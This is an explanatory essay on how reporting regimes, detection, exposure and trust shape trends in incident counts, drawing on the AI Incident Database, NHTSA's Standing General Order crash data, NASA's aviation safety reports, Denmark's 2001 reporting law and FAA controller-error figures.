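# How changes in reporting rules distort trends in AI and automation incident data

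## How an event becomes a count

Incident data are records of crashes, near misses and harms involving a technology. Regulators use them to look for defects, and researchers use them to study how systems fail. Many readers also use them to judge whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, usually by comparing this year's number of incidents with last year's. Those numbers depend on how the technology behaves, but also on how much people use it and who has to report what.

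According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. AI systems may have become more likely to cause harm each time someone uses them. People may also have used them more, with the risk per use unchanged or even falling. Journalists may have covered a larger share of the harms, or volunteers may have sent the database a larger share of the coverage. Any mixture of these could have produced the rise. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count conflates at least three factors: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use.

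### Incidents, reports and records

An incident is an event that a reporting system defines as harmful or potentially harmful, and the definition differs between systems. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD reserves the word for events that led to harm and puts events that could plausibly do so in a separate category of "hazards". A near miss therefore counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other definitions, and also finds no settled answer on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

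A report is a document that describes an incident, such as a company's crash form or a newspaper article. A record is the resulting entry in a dataset, and it may stand for a single report or for a whole incident. Reports and incidents seldom match one to one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives totals of 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 2025. The copy that Mengesha and colleagues analysed in 2026 held 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, close to five per incident. From the first of these counts to the last, the number of incidents grew by a factor of about 1.9 and the number of reports by about 2.3, so an analyst who counted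 reports would have found faster growth in the same collection than one who counted incidents.

Crash data can also count one event several times. Auto Innovators (2021), a carmakers' trade association, pointed out that a single crash could generate four reports under the federal rules of the time: one from the carmaker and one each from the suppliers of the camera, the radar and the processors. The opposite error is to count harm to many people as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a coordinated malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

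The rules and practices that govern this process make up a reporting regime. They determine who reports, the reporting threshold (the least severe event that someone must report, or normally does), the deadline, the penalty for failing to report, and what the public can see. The US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers all five. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names. It lists the outcomes that make a crash reportable and allows five days to report the most serious crashes. Companies that report late or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, though companies may ask it to withhold three items, including the crash narrative.

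A change to any of these parts can alter the count while the number of crashes stays the same. Other features of a regime affect the count less directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) covers the purpose of the system, the anonymity of reporters and what the recipient does with a report, all of which affect how willing people are to report.

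### One crash, six stages

Much of the best data on automation concerns cars, and NHTSA's data separate two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions such as a particular city or type of road. ADS covers Levels 3 to 5 on a scale set by SAE, an engineering society, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when prompted. Driverless robotaxis use ADS. Level 2 advanced driver assistance (Level 2 ADAS) can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must stay attentive throughout. Level 2 systems are already in millions of cars, most of them privately owned.

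Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel into a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The stages also fit a regulator's dataset reasonably well. In a hypothetical crash, a privately owned car with its Level 2 system switched on drifts into a barrier. The air bags fire and the driver walks away.

Detection requires a noticeable harm, which the crash plainly is. Many AI harms go undetected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. The next step, attribution, requires someone to recognise that automation played a part. If the driver puts the crash down to a moment of inattention and never mentions the Level 2 system, it may enter the statistics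 as an ordinary crash. Recording requires that evidence of the system's involvement exist and survive. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, many Level 2 systems have limited ability to log whether they were switched on.

An event is disclosed only if someone who will report it learns of it. A car that transmits data may alert its manufacturer to a crash almost at once, but with other cars the manufacturer may never hear of the crash unless the owner gets in touch. The company's legal duty to report starts only when it has notice of the crash, which can come from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

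Capture is the point at which the report enters the dataset that analysts use. NHTSA puts reports that do not give the type of automation in a separate file, so an analyst who downloads only the Level 2 file will miss them. The last test is whether the crash is in scope. A Level 2 crash qualifies if an air bag fires, so this one counts. If the car had only scraped the barrier and nobody had been hurt, the crash would not have qualified, but the same scrape by an ADS vehicle would have if it caused more than $1,000 of damage. Companies with a legal duty to report apply the scope test themselves before filing, so it comes earlier than in a database where editors sort through news.

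The reporting fraction is the share of qualifying events that end up in the data. It is the product of the pass rates at each stage, with each rate measured among the events that passed the stage before. Suppose a qualifying event has to pass five stages and has an 80% chance at each. The reporting fraction is then 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. If better logging raises one of the pass rates to 100%, the reporting fraction rises to 41%, and the count grows by a quarter even though the number of qualifying events on the road stays the same.

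### The count as a product

These pieces fit together in one identity:

count = exposure × event rate × reporting fraction + duplicates + false reports

Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could occur, such as miles driven, flights or conversations. The event rate is the number of qualifying events per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reports them. Multiplying the two gives the true number of events, and the reporting fraction is the share of those events that reach the data. Duplicates are extra records of an event already counted. False reports are records of events that did not happen or did not qualify. The federal crash order likely produces some false reports, since companies must report allegations they have not verified.

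The identity is true by definition, but it shows how much an analyst has to know. If duplicates and false reports are negligible, the growth factor of the count is the product of the growth factors of exposure, the event rate and the reporting fraction. Moderate changes in each can therefore produce a large change in the count, and a fall in one can hide a rise in another.

In a hypothetical example, use of a system doubles in a year, each use becomes 20% less likely to cause an incident, and the share of incidents that are reported rises from 10% to 15%.

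| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.0 |
| Event rate (per 1,000 uses) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Events that occur | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Events in the data | 100 | 240 | 2.4 |

The count rises 2.4-fold even though each use becomes safer, and 600 more events occur in the second year than in the first. Whether risk rises therefore depends on whether the question is about a single use or society as a whole, and the count of 240 measures neither kind of risk.

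The same arithmetic applies to the AI Incident Database, whose count grew by a factor of 1.55. Assuming the reporting fraction stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22% if relevant use doubled, or rose by 55% if use stayed flat. The two counts alone are not enough to determine which is correct.

The reporting fraction is an average over events of very different severity, so it can change without anybody reporting differently. For example, if 90% of 100 serious events and 10% of 900 minor ones reach the data, the count is 180 and the overall reporting fraction is 18%. If the number of minor events then falls by half, the count drops by 25% to 135, although the true number of events has fallen by 45%. The reporting fraction has risen to about 25%.

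### Constant and changing bias

A count can show the correct relative trend even when few events are reported, as long as the fraction reported stays constant. If 10% of events reached the data in both years of the example above, the count would go from 100 to 160, which is far below the true numbers but still a 60% increase. A changing fraction distorts the trend as well as the level. If the fraction rose from 10% to 15%, the same 60% increase in events would appear as a 140% increase.

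Mengesha and colleagues compare pairs of periods instead of estimating absolute risk, arguing that stable biases cancel out as long as the method of measurement stays fixed. The argument is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. They count 537 ADS incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and express high confidence in this 1.9-fold rise. But the reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025. The new version set a damage threshold for minor ADS crashes and removed most duplicate reporting. Other things being equal, both changes would lower the 2025 count, so the true rise may have been steeper, unless companies also became better at finding and reporting crashes.

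Changes in news coverage probably push news-based counts of AI incidents both up and down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. These effects need not cancel in any given year, and the paper's guess is that underreporting heavily dominates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes that reports can also trail events by days or months, so the most recent period tends to show fewer incidents than it will later. Stanford HAI likewise warns that the totals for past years continue to change.

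Even when reporting habits hold steady, duplicates and false reports distort the trend unless they grow in proportion to the genuine entries. Fifty such entries in each year would turn the 60% rise from 100 to 160 into a 40% rise from 150 to 210. A bias that is constant over time can also differ between companies. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more. Each company's own trend might then be usable, but a ranking of the companies would not be, and the combined trend would shift if the company with better data links gained market share.

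### Mandatory, media-based and voluntary collection

How stable the reporting fraction is likely to be depends in part on how the data are collected.

Under mandatory reporting, a law or order requires named parties to report events above a threshold. Analysts can at least read the rule and see when it changed. The data are still incomplete because a company can report only the events it knows about. An amendment to the rule can also change the count abruptly.

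In media-based collection, editors or software sort published accounts, mostly news articles, into incidents. Nobody involved in the event has to cooperate. The reporting fraction depends on what journalists find worth covering. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to identifiable English-speaking victims to be recorded far more often than slow or diffuse ones.

Voluntary reports often come from the people who made the mistake or saw it happen. They can include near misses that no law covers and no newspaper would print. But as Wei and Heim point out, fear of a fine can keep these people silent, which is one reason the US aviation regulator had its Aviation Safety Reporting System run by NASA, which has no power over airlines. A rise in voluntary reports may therefore mean that danger has increased or that more people trust the system enough to report.

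## Voluntary reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of unsafe events in US aviation from people who were involved in them or saw them. It has run since April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports.

NASA's voluntary reporting system for US aviation grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too soon and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's own pilots heard about it. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation,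 agreed to fund a shared reporting system that NASA would run as a neutral party.

### From the cockpit to the database

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, but most reports come from pilots. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 and general aviation pilots, who fly mostly private and business aircraft, sent 1,418. Flight attendants sent 1,302 and air traffic controllers sent 266.

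Pilots have a practical reason to report their own mistakes. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, a report filed within ten days can spare the pilot a fine or a suspended licence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. If the pilot meets these conditions, the FAA can still find a violation but waives the penalty. NASA keeps reporters' names confidential, and the FAA may not ask for them.

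Two analysts read each report within five working days. They give it a broad category, check whether it describes a hazard that needs an urgent alert, and group it with any other reports of the same event. They then choose some reports for full analysis, in which an analyst may phone the reporter for details before coding the event in standard terms. NASA removes all identifying information, destroys the original report and adds the coded record to a public database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports.

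Because analysts fully code only some reports, there can be far fewer coded records than reported incidents. A US Airways presentation on altitude errors gives NASA's totals of fully coded incidents as 3,018 for 1995, 3,149 for 1996 and 3,076 for 1997. In 1994, NASA received reports of 26,413 separate incidents. The steady total of about 3,000 may depend more on how many reports the analysts had time to code than on how many incidents took place.

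### Why intake rises

In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 8,841 a month, about 22 times as many, and by April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000. Air travel also grew over the same period, but by far less.

| Year | Reports received | Change from previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 90,100 | |
| 2015 | 92,228 | +2% |
| 2016 | 91,970 | 0% |
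| 2017 | 94,302 | +3% |
| 2018 | 99,010 | +5% |
| 2019 | 107,879 | +9% |
| 2020 | 65,656 | −39% |
| 2021 | 85,541 | +30% |
| 2022 | 95,509 | +12% |
| 2023 | 106,087 | +11% |

Reports almost certainly fell in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, leaving fewer flights to report on. The 20% rise from 2014 to 2019 is harder to interpret, because reports can increase for several reasons other than greater danger.

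Voluntary reports to NASA can increase because filing becomes easier. Reporters once had to post a paper form but can now file online. Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report safety problems to their own company with some protection from punishment, have also spread. NASA receives reports from these programmes electronically, so a pilot who has already told the airline need not fill in a second form. An airline that starts such a programme can therefore send NASA many more reports even if its flights are as safe as before.

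Trust in a reporting scheme has a similar effect. In Britain, reports of "level busts", in which an aircraft departs from its assigned altitude, dipped in 1993 and began to rise again when the air traffic company NATS relaunched its reporting scheme in 1994. A NATS manager quoted by Learmount in FlightGlobal attributed the apparent increase mainly to controllers' and pilots' growing confidence in the scheme. The manager also said that data shared with a few airlines suggested the true number could be up to three times the reported one. If so, as few as a third of level busts may have been reported, which left plenty of room for that share to rise.

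### What 34,404 altitude overshoots show

NASA has never presented its reports as a statistical sample. NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of reports with a note on their statistical use, explains that the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year could be more than half of those that occur or only a small fraction. Some pilots have never heard of the reporting system, and others are unwilling to use it. Near misses may therefore seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there are more willing to report them.

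The reports do give a lower bound on the true total. From 1988 to 1994, for example, the system received 34,404 reports of altitude overshoots, in which an aircraft climbs or descends past the altitude where it should have stopped. NASA (1996) concludes that at least that many occurred, and probably many more. The reported overshoots alone average more than 13 a day, and a regulator does not need to know the true total to decide that they deserve attention.

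The reasoning requires that each counted event happened and was counted only once. NASA checks for duplicates by matching reports. In 1994 it received 32,272 reports and found that 5,859 of them described incidents it already knew about. It has no comparable check on whether the events happened, since it does not investigate what reporters say. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Still, a pilot has little to gain by admitting to an overshoot that never happened, so false reports are unlikely to account for much of the 34,404.

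The figure cannot be turned into a rate, even with good data on the number of flights, because nobody knows what share of overshoots went unreported. It also cannot be used to rank causes. Over the same seven years, the system received reports of only 4,424 operational errors by air traffic controllers, about an eighth of the number of overshoots. But NASA notes that pilots filed about 96% of reports and controllers about 3%, which fills the database with pilots' errors. Computers at air traffic control centres also caught many altitude errors that brought aircraft too close together, and NASA believes this led to a disproportionate number of reports of such errors.

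Trends in voluntary reports can also mislead. In 1994 the system received reports of 4,381 overshoots, 12% below the average for the previous six years. Pilots may have overshot less often, or fewer of those who did may have reported it. Each count is only a lower bound on the number of events, and it can fall while that number rises. If 5,000 of 6,000 overshoots are reported in one year and 4,000 of 20,000 in the next, both counts are valid lower bounds, but reports fall by a fifth while overshoots more than triple. To prove a rise, an analyst would need a count for the later year that exceeded the maximum possible number of events in the earlier one, and voluntary reports don't provide that maximum.

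Flight Safety Foundation's *Research Identifies Common Errors* (1993) states that reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) "confirm" a growing number of altitude deviations, but only the number of reports is known to have grown. The FAA advises against using ASRS data for trends in general and recommends using them to find hazards that merit further study. NASA likewise sees the reports' main value in their narratives, where pilots and controllers explain what happened and why.

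### Denmark's 2001 law

A change in Danish law shows how much protection can matter. In 2000, people in Danish aviation were worried that controllers were not reporting cases where aircraft came too close together, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an account by the head of incident investigation at the country's air traffic control company. Controllers feared punishment, particularly when they were partly to blame. Industry representatives explained the problem to a parliamentary committee, and parliament passed a new law in 2001.

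The law made reporting compulsory for controllers, pilots, aircraft mechanics and certified airports. Anyone who reports an event within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it, unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and so is revealing a reporter's identity. If a report shows that a controller lacks competence, the employer can still retrain them or take them off duty, but not as a punishment.

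Denmark described the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN aviation agency. Reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75% compared with the older scheme, under which pilots could file reports but had no guarantee against prosecution or release of their reports to the press. The authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. The paper gives no earlier count for that category, saying only that such occurrences had previously gone unreported.

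Flying in Denmark is unlikely to have become 75% more dangerous in two years. More flying is also unlikely to explain the rise in reports, because the law took effect in August 2001, just before the September 11 attacks reduced air travel. If the number of qualifying events stayed the same, the older scheme captured at most 57% of them (1 divided by 1.75), and less if the new one also missed some.

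The figures do not show which part of the law caused the change. Denmark introduced a legal duty to report, immunity and stronger confidentiality together, and the regulator also issued new guidance on what to report. A country that introduced only the duty or only immunity might see quite different results.

### Whether more reports mean a safer organisation

Many safety specialists regard a large number of reports as a good sign. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, argues that workers will report their errors only in an atmosphere of trust, and that an organisation needs those reports to learn. *Reporting culture*, from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, adds that most reports in a healthy reporting culture concern minor occurrences, many of which never compromised safety.

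This is a good reason to be suspicious of an organisation that reports almost nothing, but the organisation with the most reports is not necessarily the safest. Suppose three airlines of equal size have 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety events a year. The first reports 60% of its events and the other two report 20%, which gives 300, 200 and 400 reports. The safest airline files more reports than the second, which fits the theory, but the most dangerous airline files the most.

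Organisations also interpret changes in the number of reports in opposite ways. Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* covers 2,079 reports of 1,458 events at charter operators and treats a fall in volume as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. The foundation also promises to watch for "reporting fatigue", which would also reduce the number of reports. If organisations take a rise as a sign of trust and a fall as a sign of safety, they will never treat either as bad news. The foundation's mid-2026 review of the same programme, *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, calls the two largest categories statistically reliable and notes that they bring in hundreds of reports a year. Large numbers of reports reduce the effect of chance but do not correct for a change in who reports.

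To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare reporting rates with outcomes that do not depend on the same people's willingness to report. Accidents are the obvious choice for airlines, but they are so rare that a real difference between two companies could easily go unnoticed. Suppose two airlines each operate 200,000 flights a year, one with an accident rate of one per million flights and the other with a rate of two per million. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be two for the first airline and four for the second. The riskier airline would, by chance, have no more accidents than the safer one about 27% of the time.

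Hospitals have far more deaths and infections to analyse, but some treat sicker patients than others. Those hospitals may have both more incidents to report and more deaths, which could hide any benefit of a good reporting culture. Researchers would need to adjust for how ill patients were on arrival. Even then, a well-funded hospital might report more and have better outcomes simply because it has more staff.

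Traditional safety metrics can also lag behind what staff notice. Lofquist describes a reorganisation in Norwegian aviation during which pilots and controllers believed safety had noticeably declined over five years, while incident and accident reports showed no measurable decline. The staff may have been wrong, or the metrics may have been too slow or too coarse to pick up the change. The British and Danish cases are good evidence that trust and legal protection bring in more reports. Neither includes a comparison of reporting with accidents, so the claim that organisations with more reports are safer needs separate evidence.

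### NAOMS, a survey to find true rates

In 1997 NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a project to ask randomly selected pilots how often certain events had happened to them. *Sample Surveys*, a chapter in a review by the US National Research Council, explains that when researchers choose people by a known random method, they can estimate a rate for the whole population and calculate a margin of error. Researchers can't do this with ASRS reports, however many there are, because the reporters choose themselves.

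Interviewers telephoned pilots from April 2001 to December 2004. They first asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period, such as the past 60 days, and then how many times events such as bird strikes and engine failures had occurred, so that the answers could be used to calculate event rates. The designers consulted focus groups of 37 airline pilots and looked for events serious enough to indicate danger but common enough to show up in a survey.

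NASA had hoped to extend the survey to controllers, flight attendants and mechanics and make it permanent. It carried out only the airline pilot survey and a smaller one of general aviation. In January 2007 it handed a web version to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which did not plan to continue the survey in its original form.

An early analysis by the NAOMS team found more engine failures than the FAA's figures showed, and the team inferred that the FAA was under-reporting them. The National Research Council's *Analysis of NAOMS Questionnaires* offers another explanation, which is that the FAA used a narrower definition of engine failure. A pilot may report an engine failure because the instruments indicate one, even if a later inspection would find that only a component had failed. The survey would therefore almost certainly have produced a higher rate even if neither source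 had missed any events.

Two reviews in 2009 reached different overall judgments. *Aviation Safety* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the project's planning and design followed accepted survey principles and called it a successful proof of concept. It also found problems with the sample and noted that nobody had fully analysed the data or checked them against other sources. The National Research Council was much harsher. Its report, which Wood (2009) covered that October in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates of safety events or trends in those rates.

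Its most damaging criticism was that the survey mixed very different kinds of flying. Interviewers asked airline pilots about "commercial" aircraft, a term broad enough to include corporate jets and air taxis, and did not record which kind of flight each event happened on. From 1989 to 2008, the fatal accident rate per flight hour was more than 33 times higher under the rules that cover air taxis than for scheduled airlines. Scheduled airline hours grew by 77%, while hours under those rules fell by 25%.

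A shift in the mix of flying can create a trend by itself. Suppose an event occurs once per 1,000 hours on scheduled airlines and five times per 1,000 hours on air taxis. If air taxis' share of the hours falls from 30% to 20%, the combined rate drops 18%, from 2.2 to 1.8 per 1,000 hours, although neither kind of flying has become safer.

The answers were also unreliable. Some pilots reported 300 to 650 flights in 60 days, and the highest figure would mean nearly 11 flights every day. The National Research Council found implausible values in both the event counts and the amount of flying, so both the numerator and the denominator of the event rates were in doubt. Many pilots rounded their answers, and the interviewers made too little use of checks that could have caught impossible ones. Some questions were about things a pilot could hardly know, such as where smoke had started or whether another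 aircraft had come within 500 feet. The list NASA sampled from also produced too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small aircraft.

The council worked from data that NASA had edited to protect the pilots' anonymity. The edited data gave only the year of each interview and grouped flying hours into bands, which made the rates less precise and ruled out analysis of periods shorter than a year. Access to the unedited data would have solved these problems, but it would not have shown which type of flying each event happened in, because the interviewers never asked. The council accepted that constant biases would distort a trend less than a rate, but it warned that this might be much truer of some types of event than of others.

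Neither review rejected the idea of a survey. The National Research Council pointed to the National Crime Victimization Survey, which collects US households' accounts of crimes, whether or not they told the police. For some serious crimes that victims usually report, its totals are close to those in police records, but for other crimes they can differ widely. Researchers have traced the gaps to differences in the two sources' methods and definitions, and to errors in each. The survey took years of testing and revision to reach that standard, whereas NAOMS interviews with pilots ended after less than four years.

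## Better detection and higher counts

Denmark's law made people more willing to report events they already knew about. A count can also rise because people or machines detect more events. Controllers with no fear of punishment still cannot report a close pass that nobody saw, and a carmaker cannot report a crash it never hears of. Greater willingness to report and better detection both raise the reporting fraction. Better detection is sometimes easier to study, because new equipment tends to reach some places before others, and an analyst can compare places that have just received it with those that had it all along.

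### Air traffic control errors in 2009 and 2010

The FAA recorded an "operational error" when an air traffic controller's mistake let two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance. It counted 1,234 of these errors in fiscal year 2009 and 1,887 in 2010, a rise of 53%. From 2006 to 2009, the annual total had stayed between 1,234 and 1,391.

The FAA attributed most of the rise in controller errors to better reporting. It had introduced a programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, and software that automatically flagged losses of separation in the airspace around airports. Flying's *Controller Errors Increased 51 Percent in 2010* warned that its headline "could be deceiving" because of the no-fault policy.

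Senate and House committees asked the Transportation Department's auditors to investigate the rise. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) concluded that part of it was real. The main evidence came from the centres that guide aircraft at high altitude, which had used automatic detection for years. Errors there rose from 353 to 489, and the new software around airports could not have caused that increase.

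The auditors also found that 23% of the national increase came from a reclassification, which had little to do with either detection or willingness to report. Controllers at a Southern California facility had been working under a waiver that let aircraft land side by side at less than the usual distance. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified 147 landings as errors. The facility's count rose from 33 to 189, but would have reached only 42 without the reclassified landings.

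Separating these groups gives a clearer picture than the total does:

| | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All other facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| Reclassified landings | 0 | 147 | |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose almost as fast at the centres as at other facilities. If true errors had risen by 39% at every facility, the other facilities would have recorded about 1,220 in 2010, so new software and greater candour would account for only about 30 more. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's account.

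The comparison works only if reporting at the centres stayed the same, but controllers there may also have become more willing to report. The auditors mention two further changes that could have affected any facility. Better radar and voice replays made it easier to establish that an error had occurred, and the FAA became stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's faulty readback of an instruction. The true number of errors may also have grown at different rates in the two kinds of airspace. There is decent evidence that errors increased, but not for any particular size of increase.

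Heavier traffic does not explain the rise either. The FAA graded errors A, B or C by how close the aircraft came, and the rate of A and B errors rose 36%, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations. Category A errors, the most serious, rose from 37 to 43, which could easily be chance, and then to 55 in 2011.

The Office of Inspector General did not determine how much of the total increase was real, and concluded that the FAA had no accurate baseline for doing so. About half of the event reports in the voluntary programme described events missing from the official database. The software's data was also incomplete, because staff had to check each alert and investigated only those in which the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. The FAA estimated that reviewing the rest would add 600 to 900 reports a day to the workload of a team that then had 16 people. Even the lower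 figure comes to about 219,000 a year, more than 100 times the official number of errors in 2010. Many would not have been controllers' errors, but the count clearly depended on how many alerts the staff could review.

The count also depended on how managers classified what they found. Investigations in 2005 and 2008 showed that managers at Dallas/Fort Worth had hidden controllers' errors, in some cases by recording them as pilots' mistakes or as "non-events". In 2011 the national total was 1,895, almost unchanged from the year before. That figure leaves out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte that controllers allowed while a disabled aircraft stood too close to the runway. The FAA first classed them as runway incursions, then decided they were not events at all. Including them would have raised the total to 2,052.

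### When a carmaker has notice of a crash

A company's duty to report a crash under the Standing General Order starts when it has notice of both the crash and something that makes it reportable, such as an air bag firing or a trip to hospital. NHTSA defines "notice" broadly as information "from any internal or external source and in any form".

The definition covers a broad range of information, but it does not require a company to look for any. This matters most for Level 2 ADAS, where some manufacturers receive crash data wirelessly from the car (telematics) and others rely largely on customers to report crashes.

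A manufacturer can miss even fatal crashes involving its own automation. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes Ford's delay in learning of them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the second after about a month, when NTSB investigators called.

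Both cars could send data to Ford. One of the company's telematics programmes transmitted information about BlueCruise, but Ford had not designed it to capture crashes, and it did not transmit whether an air bag had fired. In Philadelphia, a separate emergency system called 911 and sent Ford some crash data, which did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Neither source was therefore enough to identify a reportable event.

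From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16. Only two listed telematics as a source, and in one of those the written description shows that the driver had told Ford.

### Tesla's share of the reports

NHTSA first published data from the order in June 2022. The data covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems. Tesla reported 273 of them, or 70%, and Honda was second with 90. Much of the news coverage led with Tesla, and *The Washington Post* put the 273 crashes in its headline. NHTSA cautioned at the time against using the figures to compare manufacturers, and it still warns users on its data page not to assume that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

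Tesla's share has since grown. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and nine had filed fewer than ten each. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. The NTSB's percentages imply that the other companies together filed about 430 reports and learned of only about a quarter of those crashes through telematics.

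The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems can account for such a gap. It cites a study of nine other large carmakers, which found that 54% of their 2023 models had lane centring. This feature comes with adaptive cruise control, so cars that have it are capable of Level 2 driving. With that many equipped cars on the road, the NTSB thinks crashes are probably going unreported. The inference is reasonable, but the study didn't measure how far people drove with the feature on. If Tesla owners use their system much more than other drivers do, part of the gap comes from that extra use rather than from underreporting.

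Telematics alone probably does not explain Tesla's lead. Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla still accounts for about 415 of the remaining 745, or 56%. If Tesla's cars had no telematics, its share might have been even higher than that, because some owners whose cars reported a crash would have contacted the company themselves. The remaining lead could come from more use, more crashes per mile or customers who are quicker to complain, but the reports do not show how much each contributes.

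Honda had 90 crashes in the first release, yet no company except Tesla had more than 99 by the end of 2025, so Honda must have added very few in three and a half years unless NHTSA removed some of the early ones. NHTSA does remove crashes from its data. Its charts showed 31 Ford crashes when its archive held 35, and the NTSB thinks NHTSA had probably decided that some did not need to be reported.

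The NTSB concluded that the database probably undercounts Level 2 crashes. In April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. In May, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed that any company technically able to receive crash data should have a duty to identify and report crashes.

NHTSA declined to change the definition of notice. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published later that month, points out that notice already includes information from any source, not only telematics. This does not answer the objection, which concerns information that never reaches the company. The agency also explained that the order is an early-warning system for defects and that it did not design the programme for like-for-like comparisons. It plans to write the order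 into permanent regulations, so the question may come up again.

Adopting the NTSB's recommendation would make the data more complete but the trend harder to interpret. The requirement would apply only to new cars, so the share of crashes reported would rise for years as new cars replaced older ones. Reported crashes could increase every year even if the actual number of crashes stayed the same, and analysts would have no single date to mark as a break in the series.

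### Late, incomplete and redacted reports

Even a company with good telematics can report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to submit most of them within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. It sent many in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

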